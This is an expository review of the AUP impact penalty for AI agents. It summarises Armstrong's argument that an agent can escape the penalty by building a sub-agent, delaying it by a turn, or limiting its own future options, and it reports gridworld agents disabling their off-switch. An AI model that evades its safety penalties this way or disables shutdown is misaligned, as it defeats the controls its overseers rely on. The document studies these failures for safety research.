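Like the 2018 formula, this one uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares acting with doing nothing at each step. The alternative, the inaction baseline, compares the world with one in which the agent had never acted. Suppose an agent earns a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the inaction baseline penalizes the agent for as long as the vase stays whole. The agent can avoid further penalties by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent once for the rescue, and doing nothing afterwards keeps the vase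 safe without further penalty.

The paper doesn't mention intent verification or replace it with another rule. It doesn't need such a rule to guard against false observations, because its agent reads the state directly. If a sub-agent replaces a forest with factories, the state includes the factories, and an auxiliary reward for trees reflects the loss whatever a camera shows. But a real robot has to infer the state from its sensors, so this assumption avoids Armstrong's problem without solving it. If the robot's auxiliary rewards depend only on sensor readings, a sub-agent can preserve those readings as before. If they depend on the robot's beliefs about the world, someone has to choose rewards that track the right things, as Armstrong had said. Turner and colleagues speculated that a few rewards related to the task would make an agent careful even if it saw only part of its world, but they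 didn't test this.

A sub-agent might also manipulate the agent's real prospects instead of its observations. A commenter on this version of AUP imagined an agent that persuades its operator to run the code of a new agent. The new agent takes over the world and gives the original agent a high primary reward, but makes the original agent's other rewards just hard enough to obtain that their attainable values stay about the same. Turner again appealed to intent verification. The commenter asked to set that rule aside, because if intent verification alone is enough to make an agent safe, then showing that an agent is safe with both tells us little about AUP.

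### Tests in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested the 2019 penalty in five small gridworlds. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and each world contained one side effect to avoid:

- pushing a crate into a corner, from which nobody could retrieve it
- bumping into a person
- disabling an off-switch
- putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt
- stopping a pallet from reaching a person

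The 2019 paper used 30 auxiliary reward functions by default, each giving every state a random number between 0 and 1. It also varied parts of the method to see which mattered.

| Version | Tests it failed |
|---|---|
| AUP with a model of the world, looking nine steps ahead | None |
| AUP without a model | Off-switch |
| Penalty on losses only | Off-switch |
| Inaction baseline | Vase |
| Comparison with the starting state | Off-switch, pallet |
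| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |

Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to discourage side effects. If the agent's ability to earn one reward had little to do with its ability to earn another, it would probably have needed a huge number of rewards before one happened to work. The result supports Turner's conjecture that attainable utilities tend to rise and fall together, at least in worlds this small.

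The version without a model failed the off-switch test because its penalty compared acting with waiting for only one step. The agent had two steps to disable the switch before being shut down. It could do nothing on the first step and still disable the switch on the second, so waiting hardly changed its attainable rewards. If the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, and each later reward counts 0.996 times as much as the one before, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250 and waiting is worth 249. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would make it 250. The version with a model avoided this by predicting what would happen if the agent kept doing nothing, much like the waiting period in the 2018 formula.

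Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, a much larger game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread according to simple rules. The agent earned rewards for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers counted damage to green cells as side effects. Their single auxiliary reward was a number that a neural network produced by compressing an image of the game. They trained the network on images from an agent's random exploration and did not choose the number to represent anything about green cells.

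Turner and colleagues compared AUP with an agent trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, without a side-effect penalty. In the task where cells appeared at random, AUP earned 111% of the PPO agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. In the easiest cell-creation task, AUP caused 27.8% of the side effects and earned more reward. Its results were weaker in a version with more green cells, where it caused 63% of the side effects but earned less reward, and in the removal task, where it avoided only about a quarter of them. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards made the results worse, which surprised Turner and colleagues because additional rewards had helped in the gridworlds.

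None of these worlds let an agent build a sub-agent. The gridworld agents could only move or wait, and the SafeLife agent could also create or destroy neighbouring cells. The SafeLife agent saw the 25 by 25 cells around itself but could not falsify what appeared there. The experiments are evidence that AUP can reduce accidental damage, but they didn't test Armstrong's objection.

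## Whether an agent can escape the penalty by limiting its own future actions

Armstrong's 2018 argument doesn't work against an agent that reads the state of its world directly, as in the 2019 version of AUP. In a series of LessWrong posts in early 2020, Armstrong made a similar argument that doesn't rely on false observations. The agent in these posts knows where everything is, and its auxiliary goal concerns a real button, but it can still avoid the penalty by building a sub-agent.

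### A sub-agent that waits two turns

Armstrong collected the series in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). A robot moves around a grid one square per turn. It earns its primary reward the first time any robot steps on a blue button in the east. The only auxiliary reward is for the first time any robot steps on a red button, which is eight moves from the starting square. Each turn of delay multiplies a reward by a fixed factor less than 1. If the reward is 1 and the factor is 0.9, the attainable value of the red button is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. One step towards the button raises this value to 0.48, and AUP penalises the difference.

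The robot can assemble three loose parts lying next to it into a second robot, the sub-agent. The first robot stays eight moves from the red button while it works, so there is no penalty. Before attaching the legs, it installs a program that makes the sub-agent do nothing for two turns and then do whatever the first robot wants. Switching the sub-agent on doesn't change the attainable value either. If the first robot now wanted to press the red button, its best plan would still be to walk there in eight moves, because the idle sub-agent could neither arrive earlier nor get in the way.

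From then on, the robot does nothing, so under the stepwise inaction baseline the penalty is zero at every later step, whatever the sub-agent does. For more complicated worlds, Armstrong suggested a sub-agent that, if the robot ever pursued the auxiliary goal, would help or hinder it just enough to keep the robot's attainable value constant. Since the robot never pursues that goal, the sub-agent can soon ignore the robot.

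The first post in the series, *Appendix*, shows how powerful the sub-agent can become. Its robot lives in a long corridor lined with alcoves, where some squares permanently give a robot the ability to teleport. The auxiliary goal is to press the red button, which the robot can reach only by teleporting, so the goal measures how close the robot is to great power. The penalty works if there is no sub-agent, because the robot then zigzags along the corridor towards the blue button, always two moves from the nearest teleporter. But if the robot builds a sub-agent, it can stay where it is while the sub-agent walks into an alcove and teleports to the blue button. Armstrong calculated that this is the better plan if walking takes three turns longer than building. In one variant, the sub-agent takes the original robot apart after committing itself to press the red button within two turns if the robot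 asks, which the robot never does.

The sub-agent can have the same objective as the robot, including the penalty. As Armstrong explained in the discussion, the penalty refers to the robot's abilities, so the sub-agent can increase its own abilities without limit.

### Results for each baseline

Krakovna objected that a stepwise baseline without a waiting period misses every delayed effect, with or without sub-agents. The 2018 formula and the most successful 2019 version both include a waiting period, so the result above doesn't apply to them directly. With a waiting period, the robot predicts what would happen if it built the sub-agent and then did nothing. Since it also plans to do this, the sub-agent can't behave well in the prediction and badly in reality. Armstrong concluded that the method then works like an inaction baseline from the moment the robot builds the sub-agent.

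Under the inaction baseline, the effect of a sub-agent depends on whether the penalty covers gains or losses in ability. If it covers only gains, the robot must stay at least eight moves from the red button. The short corridor to the blue button passes beside the red one, so the robot has to take a long, winding route. The sub-agent can use the short corridor, because its program makes it walk past the red button and the robot can't change that. Armstrong compared the sub-agent to a boulder rolling past, and there is no sensible answer to what would happen if a boulder decided to turn.

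To escape the penalty, the robot has to give up control of the sub-agent. If the sub-agent obeyed shouted orders, the robot could have the red button pressed in one turn, and its attainable value would jump. The sub-agent also can't press the red button itself, since the robot could then earn the auxiliary reward by waiting. A rule against being able to press the button has therefore become a rule against pressing it. This is why Armstrong said that AUP turns into something like twenty billion questions, an approach that penalises changes in the world rather than the ability to make them. In the teleporter world, the sub-agent would have to leave the red button alone but could still learn to teleport.

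Penalties on lost ability are more robust. Suppose there is only one pair of legs, and the robot gives them to an independent sub-agent. The robot can no longer reach the red button, so its attainable value falls from 0.43 to 0. Sending the sub-agent to press the button doesn't help for long, because the reward is available only once. The robot can avoid the penalty if the sub-agent obeys orders, but then the robot hasn't lost any ability.

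| What the penalty covers | Stepwise baseline without a wait | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in the agent's ability | Fails | Weakens to a limit on what the sub-agent does |
| Losses in the agent's ability | Fails | Holds |
| Changes in a list of facts | Fails | Holds |

A later review, *Low impact agency* (2023), draws the same distinction between gains and losses, and adds that a sub-agent does not affect a measure like twenty billion questions. However, AUP's penalty on losses, the part that survives the objection, is less useful against a takeover. In the 2019 gridworld tests, the agent penalized only for losses disabled its off-switch.

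AUP penalises both gains and losses, so a sub-agent must avoid causing either. If it has the only pair of legs, it must be ready to press the red button on command, but must take exactly as long as the robot would have taken. Armstrong compared this to keeping little cash in your pocket while carrying a bank card. Each additional auxiliary goal adds more such conditions. He admitted there would be many, but expected an intelligent agent to find a way to meet them, especially since the penalty only has to be lower than the penalty for other useful plans, not zero. This is plausible, but his examples have one auxiliary goal each, so they don't show how hard the task would be with thousands.

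Krakovna suggested choosing auxiliary goals that any active sub-agent would trigger, such as a reward for reaching any state other than the one before the agent built the sub-agent. Armstrong replied that the resulting penalty would also have to exceed the penalty for safe, useful behaviour. Such a reward is also harder to use outside a static gridworld, because the real world changes by itself and the reward would arrive whether or not the agent built anything.

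Armstrong's argument doesn't depend on sub-agents. He writes in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that an impact penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so "the agent can evade it by adding restrictions to its own future actions". If the robot could disable its own ability to turn while walking, it could take the short corridor itself. At the extreme, the robot could shut itself inside a sub-agent that has promised to obey it in circumstances that will never arise, and the pair would then be the original robot with fewer restrictions.

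### Turner's proposal to use the primary goal

Turner took the argument seriously. In the discussion of *Appendix*, Turner called keeping the formal measure of power in line with the agent's real power "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". But Turner also thought it should be possible to define the agent's own power properly, and that the fault lay in a design choice rather than in the difficulty of specifying human values.

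Three days after Armstrong's summary, Turner published a new version of AUP for highly capable agents. It started with a single auxiliary goal, survival, which gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent is active. This is usually a good proxy for power, since an agent with more resources is harder to switch off. Turner then described how an agent could defeat it by building a machine that detects any attempt to maximise survival and responds by limiting the agent to its original chance of surviving. The agent could then gain any amount of power without changing the measured value. This machine resembles the 2018 device that detects which goal the agent is pursuing, but it limits the agent's real prospects and not just its observations.

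Turner's solution was to use the primary reward *R* as the auxiliary goal too. The penalty becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{Q_R(s,\varnothing)}\,\bigl|\,Q_R(s,a)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)\,\bigr|$$

An agent seeks power to get more of *R*. It can make its survival prospects look unchanged while becoming much better at *R*, but that improvement necessarily raises the attainable value of *R*. Turner argued that the agent would have no reason to build a sub-agent that kept this value constant.

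The agent maximises *R* minus the penalty, written $R_{\text{AUP}}$, so it might seem that it could still gain on that measure while holding *R* constant. Turner's answer was an inequality. Let $V_R(s)$ be the most reward the agent could expect from state *s* if it pursued *R* as well as possible. The penalty is never negative, so any plan earns at most as much $R_{\text{AUP}}$ as it earns *R*, and therefore

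$$V_R(s)\ \ge\ V_{R_{\text{AUP}}}(s)$$

The inequality $V_R \ge V_{R_{\text{AUP}}}$ is correct, so keeping $V_R$ low also keeps $V_{R_{\text{AUP}}}$ low. But $V_R$ is only an upper bound, and it may be high from the start. An agent that could already take over the world might have a $V_R$ of 0.95 and a $V_{R_{\text{AUP}}}$ of 0.3. It could then raise $V_{R_{\text{AUP}}}$ to nearly 0.95 without changing $V_R$. Turner noted this possibility in a footnote but didn't think it was a big problem.

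After further changes, the final equation was

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\max\bigl(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s_a)]-\mathbb{E}[V_R(s_\varnothing)],\ 0\bigr)}{V_R(s)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $s_a$ is the next state if the agent acts, and $s_\varnothing$ is the next state if it does nothing. The numerator excludes the reward for the current step, so that the agent isn't penalized for succeeding at its job. It also excludes decreases, because a modest plan often uses up opportunities to earn *R*. The denominator is how much the agent loses by wasting one step.

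Dividing by the value lost by doing nothing for one step matters for a very capable agent, whose prospects are already so good that no single step changes them much. Suppose $V_R(s)$ is 0.95 and doing nothing for one step lowers it to 0.94. If the best action earns nothing immediately and one step of discounting is negligible, the numerator and denominator are both 0.01, so the penalty is the full λ. Under the earlier equation, it would have been about 0.011λ.

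Turner tested the final equation on the gridworld with the off-switch. The agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas an earlier version of AUP without a model of the world disabled it at values up to 1.

### Finishing one turn later

Armstrong told Turner privately that a sub-agent could still defeat the new equation. Turner credited the central idea to a commenter called Ofer. Suppose building a sub-agent takes *N* turns and is close to the best way to maximise *R*. The agent first commits to a program for the sub-agent. If the agent finishes building it in *N* turns, the sub-agent holds the agent back for one turn and then maximises *R*. If building takes *N* + 1 turns, the sub-agent starts maximising *R* at once.

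With *N* = 10, an agent that never pauses finishes on turn 10, and the sub-agent wastes turn 11 and starts work on turn 12. If the agent pauses once, it finishes on turn 11, and the sub-agent still starts work on turn 12. At every stage of construction, continuing and doing nothing therefore lead to the same attainable *R*, so the numerator is zero. Once the sub-agent is active, the agent does nothing and incurs no further penalty.

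The denominator could interfere with this trick. Turner specified that the agent does nothing if the denominator is zero, which happens when doing nothing is as good as the best action. The trick therefore needs some other action to be slightly better for *R* than both continuing and pausing. Armstrong's assumption that the plan is only close to optimal allows for this, but the requirement makes the construction more delicate.

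Armstrong again said that the underlying problem was the agent's ability to restrict its own future actions. Turner replied, "I basically agree", and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive to do so. Turner expected the next improvement to come from a better definition of inaction. Earlier objections had seemed fatal to AUP but turned out to be solvable, so Turner would have been surprised if this one proved insurmountable. Turner conceded that the problem had survived all the other improvements, and that this was some evidence that it was harder. That evidence seems stronger than Turner allowed, because the machine that watches for survival-seeking, the idle sub-agent and the one-turn delay all depend on the same difference between what the agent could do and what will happen.

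### Objections to using the primary goal

Krakovna also had objections to the new version that were unrelated to sub-agents. The agent's primary reward is usually a poor guide to what people want, and if it were a good one, nobody would need an impact measure. Random auxiliary rewards at least cover some of the outcomes people might care about, whereas Krakovna argued that the new version couldn't prevent side effects even in principle. She gave the example of an AI that earns reward by designing new viruses. If a virus escapes and causes a pandemic, the AI gets no better at designing viruses, so the new version wouldn't penalise it, even though it would penalise the AI for reading biology textbooks.

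She also expected the agent either to do nothing or simply to maximise *R*, depending on λ, and pointed out that Turner had tried the equation on only one gridworld. She proposed a test in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. A successful agent would choose the first option rather than switch between the other two as λ changed.

Turner accepted that the new version would do badly in SafeLife and needed more testing, but defended its purpose. Turner had conjectured that catastrophes from badly specified goals come mainly from agents seeking power. Turner wanted to deal with power first, reasoning that a very intelligent system will avoid breaking vases if people keep power over it, because breaking them would get it into trouble. Turner also agreed that an agent could avoid the penalty based on random rewards by using a device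 that held the attainable values constant. Krakovna wasn't convinced by the conjecture, and her virus example is a good reason to doubt it, since an accident can kill people without making anyone more powerful.

Shah questioned whether an agent could pursue *R* without becoming more able to pursue *R*. Unless the agent is collecting an immediate reward, making progress on a long task puts it in a better position to finish that task. Turner compared the idea to telling a factory manager to make many paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair machines, make staff work longer hours or switch to better steel, and didn't know which of these should count as increasing capacity. Turner thought these were good questions and left them for later, having already agreed that Shah and others had good arguments against the equations as they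 stood.

### Turner's later views

In the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) presented AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and stated that the thesis contained no method that reliably prevents agents from seeking power. One of its theorems shows that the AUP penalty is, roughly, at least as large as the expected difference in the agent's power between acting and doing nothing, where power means the average attainable value over many reward functions. This is more informative than the 2018 theorem, which allowed the penalty to be arbitrarily small, but it concerns the agent's own power, which Armstrong's sub-agent leaves unchanged.

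The thesis lists several open questions about AUP, including how many auxiliary rewards it needs, but sub-agents aren't among them. In an endnote, Turner wrote of the listed questions, "I doubt their importance to the empirical future success of AI alignment", and advised people who wanted to reduce extinction risk to work on something else.

Turner later added a warning to the 2020 proposal that it had made a serious mistake in treating a reward function as a specification of what the agent wants. Reward changes an AI during training, somewhat as a learning rate does, and the trained system need not want reward at all. This weakens Armstrong's objection, because his agent builds a sub-agent as a result of searching for the plan with the highest score after the penalty, and a trained system may not do that. It also weakens the case for the penalty, since including one in the reward may not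 produce a system that tries to keep its impact low.

### Extensions of AUP in 2025 and 2026

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes a form of AUP in a framework for corrigible agents, which accept correction and shutdown. The agent has five objectives: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The framework weights them so that the task can't outweigh the others.

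The low-impact objective uses *k* auxiliary functions, $u_1,\dots,u_k$, each of which gives a state of the world a value between 0 and 1:

$$\text{Penalty}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{b_\varnothing}[u_i(S)]-\mathbb{E}_{b'}[u_i(S)]\,\Bigr|$$

Here $b'$ is what the agent expects the next state *S* to be after its action, and $b_\varnothing$ is the belief it uses for comparison. In the 2025 version, inaction leaves the world unchanged, so the agent could incur a penalty for changes that would have happened anyway. In the version published in February 2026, Nayebi used a stepwise inaction baseline that lets the rest of the world change.

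Unlike AUP, this formula contains no maximum over what the agent could do. It compares the expected values of states, as one of Armstrong and Levinstein's methods did. An agent therefore can't lower the penalty just by restricting its own options, unless one of the auxiliary functions measures them. But the formula measures changes only one step ahead. A sub-agent that does nothing for its first two turns might barely change the auxiliary values at the step that creates it. The original agent could then choose to do nothing, and the baseline would include the sub-agent's actions as part of the changing world.

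Other parts of the framework offer more protection. The agent must wait for a person's approval before it acts, so the person can stop it from building a sub-agent. Nayebi also defined a special action for creating sub-agents, which gives them the same five objectives as the original. This would rule out Armstrong's sub-agent if the agent used that action, but Armstrong's robot assembles a machine from loose parts with its ordinary movements. Armstrong used the boulder to illustrate the difficulty of recognising such a machine. Nayebi proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility, although checks over a limited number of steps are feasible. The 2026 paper cites the 2019 version of AUP but not Armstrong's posts on sub-agents.

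*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the futures AUP protects are "the agent's own options". It proposes instead to constrain harm to the people affected and let the agent pursue its own objective within that constraint. An agent couldn't loosen such a constraint merely by limiting its own future actions, but the designers would have to specify what counts as harm, which Turner had hoped to avoid.
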